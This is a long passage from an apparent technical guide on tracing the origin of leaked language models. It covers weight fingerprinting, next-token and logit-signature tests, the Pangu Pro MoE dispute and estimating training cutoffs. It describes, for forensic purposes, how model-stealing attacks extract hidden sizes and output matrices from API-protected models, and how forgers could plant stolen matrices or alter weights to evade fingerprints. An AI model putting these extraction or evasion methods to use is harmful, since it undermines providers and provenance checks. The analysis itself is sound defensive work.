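Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, of which 69 were related and 141 unrelated. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The four derivatives of Llama 2 that they report in detail all had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could normally represent. One was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2's own training. The p-values for four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the original LLaMA, which is unrelated, than to its derivative Code Llama.

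Miqu's p-value with Llama 2 70B was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. This confirms the part of Mensch's account that outsiders could check and shows that the match was still detectable after Miqu was quantized.

This test fails if someone reorders B's units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that handles reordering. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, and reordering the units means moving both sets together. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the matches agree. Its results aren't mathematically guaranteed to be true p-values, but on the 141 independent pairs of models they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Every related pair scored at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

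The second test also works on parts of models. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had kept. The test still detected the relationship between two models when the researchers replaced the feed-forward part of a layer with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They tried this separately on each of the 32 layers of a Llama 2 derivative.

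### Undoing the reordering first

Zeng's later method, *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tries to reverse any reordering before comparing the weights. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, it matches each column of one model's embedding table with the most similar column of the other's, one to one, allowing for flipped signs. It then applies that order to the W_Q and W_K matrices and compares them layer by layer, using the corrected form of CKA. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first finds the best pairing of layers.

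In tests, AWM perfectly separated 60 pairs of related models from 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included derivatives with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, pruned models and models adapted to handle images. They also included *upcycled* models, which developers make by copying a smaller model's weights into a larger one, usually a mixture of experts, and training the result. The comparison took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

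AWM made no false matches on 90 unrelated pairs, but if the pairs were independent, its true false-match rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that most evaluations in this field use fine-tuned models, which are easier to trace, and may give a false sense of security.

Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, works in a similar way but gives a p-value. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's embedding table onto the other's, then adds up the diagonal entries of that rotation. For unrelated models the rotation is random, and the total is usually within a few units of zero. For a derivative with its columns in the original order, hardly any rotation is needed, so the total is close to the number of columns, d. If t is the highest total that any reordering of the columns can give, the p-value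 is

d! × exp(−t²/2).

The factor d! corrects for searching every possible order. With 4,096 columns, the result drops below 1 once t passes about 245, only 6 percent of its maximum. MDIR classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly. However, a developer could copy an embedding table and train everything else from scratch, so an analyst who finds a match should test the other matrices too.

### Singular values and the amount of later training

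The method Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 has two parts, both based on singular values. The first, called Trace, takes the square root of the sum of the squared singular values of a matrix in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. It then calculates the correlation between the two models' curves. The score is the average correlation over seven types of matrix.

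The researchers say they tested more than 110 pairs of models. They list 57 pairs of real models: 27 unrelated pairs, 10 pairs of different sizes from the same series, and 20 pairs of a base model and its derivative. The rest are the same pairs with slight random noise added to the weights.

Both Trace and AWM separated derivatives from all other pairs without error. Under Trace, derivatives scored at least 0.997, same-series pairs at most 0.930 and unrelated pairs at most 0.622. Given one same-series pair and one unrelated pair, Trace scored the same-series pair higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the best earlier method. Its scores could therefore give a weak hint of a developer's habits even when models share no weights. The hint is weak because some unrelated pairs outscore same-series ones. For example, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies,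 scored 0.62, higher than the 0.45 for Llama 2's own 7B and 13B versions.

In the noise tests, Trace fell from 0.617 to 0.029 for the 2B and 7B versions of Google's Gemma. Noise that small should barely change the sum of squares, so there may be an error in the calculation.

The second part, subspace alignment, estimates how much further training a derivative has had. It takes the 256 strongest directions of each matrix and measures how closely they align with the parent's. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of one dataset, and scores fell steadily from 0.976 to 0.889. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208 against its base model. If an unknown model matches several members of a family, this measure can help show which is closest.

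The table summarizes which changes each method has survived in these studies. A dash means that the change was not among the main tests.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Merging | Long further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Yes | Weakly, if whole units are gone | Yes, if the merge averages weights | Weakly, after 700 billion tokens |
| REEF | Yes, but unrelated models can also score high | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 700 billion tokens |
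| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with the second test | Yes, and it can find the shared parts | Yes, up to 750 billion tokens |
| AWM | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, up to 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Trace | Yes | Yes, if only single weights are gone | Yes | – |

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights Huawei had published, from a competitor's model. Huawei had presented it as its own, trained on 13 trillion tokens. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six names but no institution.

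For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of all the numbers in W_Q, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gives a curve across the layers. They did the same for W_K, W_V and W_O, then correlated each of Pangu's curves with the matching curve for Qwen. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

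They had some supporting evidence. The curves for the feed-forward matrices also looked very similar, and the statistic matched several known derivatives with their parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own smaller models. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but a developer can replace a tokenizer.

Huawei denied the accusation and said the model was its own work. Critics objected that the statistic also matches unrelated models.

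The critics were right about the statistic. Chen and colleagues later calculated it for their 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five pairs scored higher than the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. Llama 2 scored 0.956 against DeepSeek's early 7B model, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.952 against Mistral 7B. On those figures, an unrelated pair has roughly a one in five chance of scoring above 0.927. The chance is higher if someone compares a model with several others and reports the best match.

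High correlations are common because the curves are often smooth and follow similar trends. If the spread in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 3, 4 and 5 in another, the correlation is 0.98, although the models share only a spread that grows with depth. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements would.

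On LeaFBench, however, the statistic classified 99.6 percent of pairs correctly. Both results can hold because accuracy depends on the cutoff. In Chen and colleagues' data, all 20 derivatives scored at least 0.997 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.957, so a cutoff of 0.98 would separate them perfectly. Pangu's score of 0.927 is well below that cutoff. But the 20 derivatives had gone through only ordinary fine-tuning, and trillions of tokens of further training might lower a descendant's score. Pangu's score is therefore weak evidence of descent, but it doesn't show that Huawei trained the model independently either.

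Trace, the newer method, is nearly the Pangu statistic with the feed-forward matrices added. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries. When the entries average about zero, as weights usually do, the square root of that sum is the standard deviation times a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. Adding the feed-forward matrices seems to be why the correlation between Llama 2 and the DeepSeek model drops from 0.956 to 0.360.

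A test that compares individual units or directions would give better evidence, and it is possible because both models' weights are public. In Chen and colleagues' results, every unrelated pair scored below 0.01 on AWM, while Mistral 7B and Mixtral, Mistral's mixture of experts, scored 0.667, which strongly suggests that Mixtral inherited weights from the smaller model. A similar score for Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu would be strong evidence that Yoon and colleagues were right. A score near zero would be strong but not conclusive evidence against them, because 13 trillion tokens is more than twice the longest further training in AWM's tests.

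### What a match leaves open

A strong match proves that two models share some ancestry, but it doesn't show which came first. Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent and its derivative from two derivatives of the same parent, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as release dates. Two models can also match because a developer began training both from the same random initial weights, in which case neither descends from the other.

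A match with a known model doesn't identify who did the later training. If Mistral had published another model that it trained from the same intermediate checkpoint as Miqu, an analyst could have looked for changes from Llama 2 that the two models shared.

A model trained from scratch matches only its own derivatives and other checkpoints from the same training, so a failed match doesn't rule out a developer. LLaMA and Llama 2 are unrelated by these tests, though Meta made both. If numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak, matched no public model, that wouldn't rule out Anthropic either, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights for outsiders to compare it with. But a match with another developer's public model would be strong evidence against the uploader's story.

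These tests don't detect distillation if the new model started from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent of the one it learned from. However, a model called distilled may not have started that way. DistilGPT-2 learned from GPT-2's outputs, but its developers had also started it from some of GPT-2's weights, so the second test linked the two with a value of about 10⁻⁶³.

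Someone who knows these methods can also alter a model to weaken a match. Zhu and colleagues found changes that defeat HuRef but not their second test, so when one method finds no match, another that relies on different parts of the model is worth trying.

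## Comparing outputs with models whose weights are secret

Comparing weights requires two sets, and an analyst with a leaked model often has only one. If the suspected developer offers its model only through an online service, the analyst can send the same prompts to the leaked model and the service and compare the answers. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, which allow much stronger tests than text alone.

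### Counting agreements on the next token

Two models with shared weights usually choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a statistical test on this:

1. Collect T short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. ("To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".)
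2. Send them to the model under test, to its suspected parent and to several control models, which should be of a similar kind but known to be unrelated.
3. Record each model's most likely next token. If a service picks tokens at random, repeat the prompt and take the most frequent one.
4. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the tested model agrees with the suspected parent, and μ_c, its agreement with each control.
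5. Claim descent only if μ is significantly higher than every μ_c.

The last step uses a z-test, where μ̄ is the average of the two shares:

z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/T)

Suppose a leaked model agrees with the suspect's service on 46 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. With 100 prompts, z is 0.86, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. With 1,000 prompts, z is 2.71, and chance would produce it about one time in 300. If there are several controls, the test uses stricter cutoffs to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

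Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of public models, over 600 in all, with 3,000 prompts per model. Precision, the share of claimed derivations that were real, was 90 to 95 percent. Recall, the share of real derivations that the test found, was 80 to 90 percent. When they named a suspected parent in advance, as an analyst with a leak usually can, precision was close to 100 percent.

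For models with under 1 billion weights, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. A large sample makes even a small difference statistically significant, and small differences can come from similar training data. The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 percent on one collection and below 10 percent on the other, which included specialized models. A medical model will agree more with any other medical model than with general ones, so the controls for testing it need to include some medical models.

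The tested models were open and had at most 4 billion weights, and nobody was trying to hide their origin. A commercial service is harder to test because it adds a chat template and hidden instructions, which change the next token. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to models with several sources. Its method returns a set of models that should include every true relative with a chosen probability.

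### The output layer as a signature

If the service returns probabilities, the analyst can check them against the leaked model's last layer. That layer takes a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a list of raw scores, or *logits*:

ℓ = W h

The model's *hidden size*, d, is much smaller than v. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B has 128,256 logits, but only 8,192 numbers determine them. Its logits therefore always lie in an 8,192-dimensional part of a 128,256-dimensional space, and W determines which part.

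A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows how this works. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If h = (a, b), the logits are a, b, a + b and a − b. The third and fourth logits add up to twice the first for every prompt.

Services normally return *logprobs*, the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. To get them, the model subtracts the same number from every logit, so this rule still holds. For h = (0.6, 0.8), the logprobs are −1.588, −1.388, −0.788 and −2.388. The last two add up to −3.176, which is twice −1.588. A different model might give the four tokens probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The last two logprobs then add up to −3.912, while twice the first is −1.833, so these logprobs can't have come from W.

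A real model has many thousands of such rules, but the analyst needs more than d + 1 scores from the same answer to check any of them, where d is the hidden size. With only 20 scores and a hidden size in the thousands, some hidden state h almost always fits the scores exactly.

Two groups worked out how to exploit this in March 2024. At the time, OpenAI's service returned only the top five logprobs but let users raise the score of chosen tokens, which pushed those tokens into the top five. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed how to subtract the boost and recover the original scores of four tokens per request. An analyst who has a leaked W with a hidden size of 4,096 could collect 4,200 scores this way in 1,050 requests.

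The signature is specific enough to distinguish successive checkpoints of the same model. Finlayson and colleagues found that one output from a checkpoint of Pythia, a series of open research models, fitted that checkpoint's matrix but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. The test also works without knowing the prompt, so hidden instructions don't interfere. But even slight fine-tuning of the output layer breaks the match, so the test misses closely related models.

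*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the hidden size of secret models by collecting many outputs and counting how many independent directions they spanned. It found 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. If a leaked model's hidden size differs from the secret model's, the two can't be the same model. A match is weak evidence because many models share the same few sizes. A developer can also disguise the size by adding noise in extra dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make the 768-wide GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

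### What services still return

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Access to logprobs has since shrunk further. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented limits of 20 tokens for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some newer models return none. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew logprobs starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. In the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models".

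Outsiders therefore can't use this test on numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak. Anthropic could still run it privately, but only against the same checkpoint, because the output layer would have changed as training continued.

### Signatures that are harder to forge

The 2024 attacks could also help forgers. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire output matrices of ada and babbage for under $20, up to an unknown linear transformation that doesn't affect the space the logits lie in. A forger could put a matrix stolen this way into a fake leak, which would then pass the test above.

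*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) adds a second condition that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current models rescale h to a fixed length just before the output layer, so h lies on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every genuine output lies on its surface.

In the toy example, suppose the fixed length is 1. The third logprob minus the first gives b = −0.788 + 1.588 = 0.8. The second minus the first gives b − a = 0.2, so a = 0.6. Then a² + b² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as required. An output made from h = (1.2, 1.6) would satisfy the earlier rule but not this one, because 1.2² + 1.6² = 4.

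Finlayson and colleagues adjusted outputs from four open models to fit one another's output spaces, as a forger would, and then tested them. The true source was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the second-to-last checkpoint of the same model.

To forge this signature, an attacker would have to work out the ellipse from the service's outputs. For a model with a hidden size of 8,192, that takes about 33.6 million outputs, which would have cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices in September 2025. Extrapolating from much smaller cases, the researchers estimated that their program would take thousands of years to do the calculation. The obstacle for an honest analyst is getting enough logprobs, since this check needs about as many per answer as the simpler one.

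*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. In the toy model, the first token's score is the average of the third's and fourth's, so it always ranks between them, and only 8 of the 24 orders can occur. In a real model, only a tiny fraction of orders can occur, and a standard optimization program can check whether a leaked W could have produced a given order.

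They argue that if a leaked matrix can produce the rankings a service returns, the leaker must have had access to the real weights. They proved that constructing another matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard typical ones are. In a small experiment, they tried to fit a matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns to another matrix's rankings. They usually failed with more than 50 rankings, and the matrices that did fit a smaller set reproduced none of 2,000 new ones.

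If the leaked matrix can't produce the rankings, it isn't the one the service is using, but it may still be genuine. A single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122 made every match fail, as did storing the weights at lower precision. Miqu was a quantized copy of an old model, so it would probably have failed to match Mistral Medium even if one was an early checkpoint of the other.

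The ranking test also needs long lists of top tokens. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B, an open model, from its instruction-tuned version required the top 2,481, but services that return top tokens at all usually return at most 20. If a service lets users ban tokens, the analyst could still recover the order by banning the top token, seeing which one replaces it, and repeating.

### TokenPrint

A less exact test can still recognize a model after fine-tuning or quantization. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) gave models 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens for each. It scored two models by dividing the number of tokens that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. If two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. It compared the tokens as text, so the models could have different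 tokenizers.

They tested 32 open models from nine families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights each. Some tokens are common after almost any prompt, so they also calculated an adjusted score that subtracts the overlap between answers to different prompts.

| Relationship | Average score | Adjusted score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, without shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
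| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Different sizes in one model line | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Not known to be related | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The first row is a problem for attribution because models that share data but no weights scored at least as high as models that share weights. All three pairs in that row are pairs of Pythia models, but the result also held across organizations. GPT-NeoX-20B, RWKV and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile, the same public text collection as Pythia. Their adjusted scores against Pythia averaged 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models in the same test.

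Wu and colleagues also tried to find the base models of five distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The documented base ranked first among 33 candidates in one case and second in the other four. In those four cases, the top-ranked model was a close relative, such as the instruction-tuned version of the same base. TokenPrint is therefore good for narrowing the search to a few models, whose weights the analyst can then compare if they are public.

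Quantization changed the results only moderately. A distilled 32-billion-weight model scored 0.92 against its own 8-bit version and 0.85 against its 4-bit version. Another model of that size scored 0.82 against its 4-bit version. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against each other, so a score in the low 0.80s could come from either a 4-bit copy or a fine-tune.

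Distinguishing related from unrelated models worked nearly as well with only the top five tokens, which is within the limits of services that still return logprobs. (Given one related pair of models and one unrelated pair, the related pair scored higher 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for 20 tokens.)

### Asking the model who made it

The easiest test is to ask the model who developed it, but the answer is weak evidence. A language model has no record of its own training and produces a likely continuation of the question, based on the text it learned from. If that text includes many conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, a model from another company may say the same. Distillation has a more direct effect, because the new model's training examples can include the original model's statements about itself.

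A model's answer about who developed it is also easy to change. A forger can fine-tune a model to name any company, and a service can supply a name in its hidden instructions. For some models, one name would be incomplete. Meta trained the base of DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, and DeepSeek trained it further, so either company could be a reasonable answer.

An analyst with the weights can at least remove the effect of hidden instructions. The best approach is to ask the model who developed it in several languages, with no system message, and to measure the probability of each company's name instead of relying on one reply. A name that contradicts the uploader's story is worth following up, since it may show whose outputs were in the training data. The Kimi model that Xi disguised with false token counts gave its correct name. But a pretrained model not trained for conversation, as numbat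 supposedly is, may continue the question with more questions instead of answering.

### Telling shared weights from distillation and shared data

Similar outputs can have three causes, and most output tests respond to all of them.

| Test | Shared weights | Distillation into new weights | Same data, separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Usually high | Can be high | Can be high |
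| TokenPrint | High | Can be high | As high as for fine-tunes |
| Output-layer signatures | Match if the output layer is unchanged | No match | No match |
| Direct comparison of weights | Match | No match | No match |

Only the last two tests can separate shared weights from the other causes. An output-layer match is strong evidence of copying, but a mismatch could mean a fine-tuned copy, a distillation or an unrelated model.

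Distillation and shared data are even harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues compared 13 local models with DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher of the distilled models. DeepSeek's service gave no logprobs for DeepSeek-V3, so they sampled its first token 24 times per prompt. The distilled Llama model's top token agreed with DeepSeek-V3's on 79 percent of prompts, but Qwen3-14B agreed on 86 percent and InternLM, from another Chinese developer, on 85. High agreement alone is therefore not a reliable sign of distillation. As a group, the distilled models didn't agree with DeepSeek-V3 noticeably more often than the others did.

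The useful comparison was with Llama 3.1 8B, the model DeepSeek had started from. It agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on only 69 percent of prompts, so the later training had raised agreement by 10 points. This comparison requires knowing the base model, which an analyst can often identify by comparing weights.

An analyst could have done the same with Miqu, using Llama 2 as the starting point. If Miqu agreed with Mistral Medium much more than Llama 2 did, Miqu's later training had probably brought it closer to Mistral's model. That training could have been Mistral's own or someone else's distillation of Mistral Medium. To tell which, someone would have had to compare Miqu's weights with Mistral's, directly or through HuRef's invariant terms.

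## Dating the training from what the model knows

An analyst can ask a model about dated events to narrow down when it was trained. If the model reliably describes an event correctly, its training continued after the event became public. Wrong answers are only weak evidence that training ended earlier, because the training data may have included hardly anything about the event.

A model's training must have ended after the latest event it can reliably describe and before its first public copy appeared in torrent or repository records. Lineage can also help date the training. Miqu descends from Llama 2, so Mistral very probably trained it between Llama 2's release in July 2023 and the leak in January 2024. By Mensch's account, training ended in September 2023, when Mistral released Mistral 7B. If Miqu had reliably described events from November 2023, that would have contradicted him.

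Developers often publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data includes little or no material. The *effective cutoff*, the date estimated by testing the model, can differ from the published one by months or years.

### Questions about dated events

The usual test is to question a model about events from successive months and look for a drop in its scores. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They chose the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, rejecting those a model could answer without having seen the news. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. The researchers counted refusals separately, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events even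 if it could answer them.

A model's answer about its training cutoff is a poor substitute for testing its knowledge. OpenAI's stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b was July 2024. When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021, but in tests of its knowledge by date, its scores dropped at September 2023.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions for each month, about financial facts that became public that month. Guessing gives 25 percent. It then fits the monthly scores with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. The first month at the low level is the *boundary*. Repeating the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions gives a range of plausible dates.

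| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90 percent of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

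The fitted curve is still above its low level in the month before the boundary, so Astra seems to have known some facts from May 2026, after its stated cutoff. By contrast, the boundary for Haiku 4.5 falls five months before July 2025, when Anthropic says the model's training data ended. It matches the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge.

Not every model gives a date. Li and colleagues found no significant decline for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

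### A worked example

Suppose leaked files appear on 20 September 2026, and an analyst asks the model 40 four-option questions about each month. The model scores about 80 percent on every month of 2025, and the table below gives its 2026 results. The last column corrects for guessing. If accuracy is a, the model knew about (a − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers.

| Month in 2026 | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy | 95 percent confidence interval | Share known |
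|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 80% | 65–90% | 73% |
| February | 26 | 65% | 50–78% | 53% |
| March | 21 | 52.5% | 37–67% | 37% |
| April | 16 | 40% | 26–55% | 20% |
| May | 11 | 27.5% | 16–43% | 3% |
| June | 9 | 22.5% | 12–38% | 0% |

A model that guessed every answer would get 21 or more right, as the tested model did for March, about once in 5,700 tries, so the tested model knew something about March. Guessing would produce April's score of 16 or more about once in 38 tries. That makes knowledge of April likely but not conclusive, because testing six months raises the chance that at least one will score this high by luck. The analyst should ask the model more questions about April. The result for May is what guessing would produce.

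Training therefore ended between March and 20 September 2026, and probably not before April. Low scores for May and June don't show that training had stopped, so they don't justify narrowing the range to "March to May". The interval for May is consistent with the model knowing roughly a quarter of the answers. Li and colleagues' curve would put the boundary in May, but it estimates when the model's knowledge runs out, which may be well before training ended.

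More questions would narrow the intervals. Near 25 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 40 questions and 6 with 200. The questions also have to cover separate events, since ten questions about one election are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 25 percent. The analyst can check this by giving the same questions to a model released before the events. Li and colleagues did so with four older Qwen2.5 models, whose average accuracy was generally close to 25 percent. A much higher score would have meant that the models could guess the answers from the questions themselves.

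### Successive versions of one document

The second method needs the probabilities a model gives to each token, so it suits leaked weights better than online services. It uses *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. When a football club changes its manager, for example, its Wikipedia page changes too. A model trained mostly on the old page will assign a higher probability to the old manager's name, and will usually have lower perplexity on the old version.

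Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, applied this idea in four steps:

1. Collect a version of each page for every month. They used 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

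Three families of models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on text from around March 2020, which matches the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. But RedPajama, a set of open models, had its lowest perplexity on text from 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A crawl from 2023 contains many old versions of Wikipedia pages, some from as far back as 2016, because other sites republish the pages without updating them. The programs developers use to remove duplicates also miss copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or new citation numbers. In RedPajama's data, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were from before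 2023.

The month of lowest perplexity is thus the month of the version the model saw most, which may be years older than its newest data, so it is a poor estimate of when training ended. Within both the Pythia and LLaMA families, this month was the same for models of different sizes, so it seems to depend mainly on the training data. If a leaked model and a public one have similar perplexity curves, they may have been trained on similar data, but this doesn't show that they share weights.

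News articles give a more direct date because publishers rarely rewrite them. Cheng and colleagues also tested 500 *New York Times* articles from each month and found that the perplexity of the Pile models rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. The results for Wikipedia pages stayed consistent with more than about 50 documents per month.

### What can make the date wrong

People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data of a model trained soon afterwards contains little about it. On Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025 and a detected cutoff of January 2025. Its average score was 1.50 for December 2024, then 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 for the next three months. The score rose to 0.46 for April 2025 and never exceeded 0.14 after that. The April score suggests that the training data ran at least three months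 past the detected cutoff.

The estimated date also depends on the subject of the questions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues found a boundary of March 2026 with questions about market prices and August 2026 with questions about economic policy. Dates for two models are comparable only if they come from the same questions.

Some drops in scores are unrelated to the end of training. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, at least a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell then and again in December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an early training phase. A change in the questions or in the web itself is a simpler explanation for a drop shared by so many models, and an analyst shouldn't treat it as a sign that two models are related.

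Later training can make a model look newer than its base. If someone fine-tunes a 2024 model on news from 2026, the test correctly dates the last training but not the original developer's work. The developer's own later training can have the same effect. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the examples of user preferences collected later contain newer facts.

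An online service can also supply facts the model never learned, through a system message or search tools. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Claude's system message mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Running leaked weights offline with no system message removes both sources.

Instructions can also change what a model reveals. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This might be hidden knowledge, but in October the press had already discussed a November visit, so the model may have guessed. Telling a model to ignore recent events does not reliably hide its training date. Liu, Wei and colleagues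 (2026) found that models given an earlier cutoff in their instructions frequently used later knowledge.

Lucky guesses are common enough that one right answer is weak evidence of when a model was trained. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Polish model 252 questions about events after its training cutoff, and it got full marks on 20 of them. They attribute these to guesses and grading errors. A question about the winner of a tennis semi-final, for instance, has only two possible answers.

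### Excluding candidates and matching siblings

Dates are most useful for ruling candidates out. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, so a leaked model that reliably knows about events in August can't be an unmodified copy of it. Stated training cutoffs are less safe than release dates, because a model may know about events a few months after its cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025. Knowledge of one event in September would be weak grounds for excluding that model, but high scores for every month up to May 2026 would be strong grounds.

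If the suspected model is available online, the analyst should give it the same questions. If it scores 70 percent on questions about a month for which the leaked model scores 25 percent, the two are unlikely to be the same checkpoint, although the leaked model could be an earlier version.

The latest possible training date for numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak, is 3 November 2026, when 凤凰网 reported on the files. Since the model supposedly has no conversational training, an analyst should measure its perplexity on dated news articles instead of asking it questions. Signs that its training data covered events from the summer of 2026 would rule out an unmodified copy of any model published before then.

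A matching date is weak evidence of a particular developer, because many developers train at about the same time. Pęzik and colleagues found a drop in July 2024 for three related DeepSeek models, but also for Mistral Medium 3. Li and colleagues found the same boundary, June 2026, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

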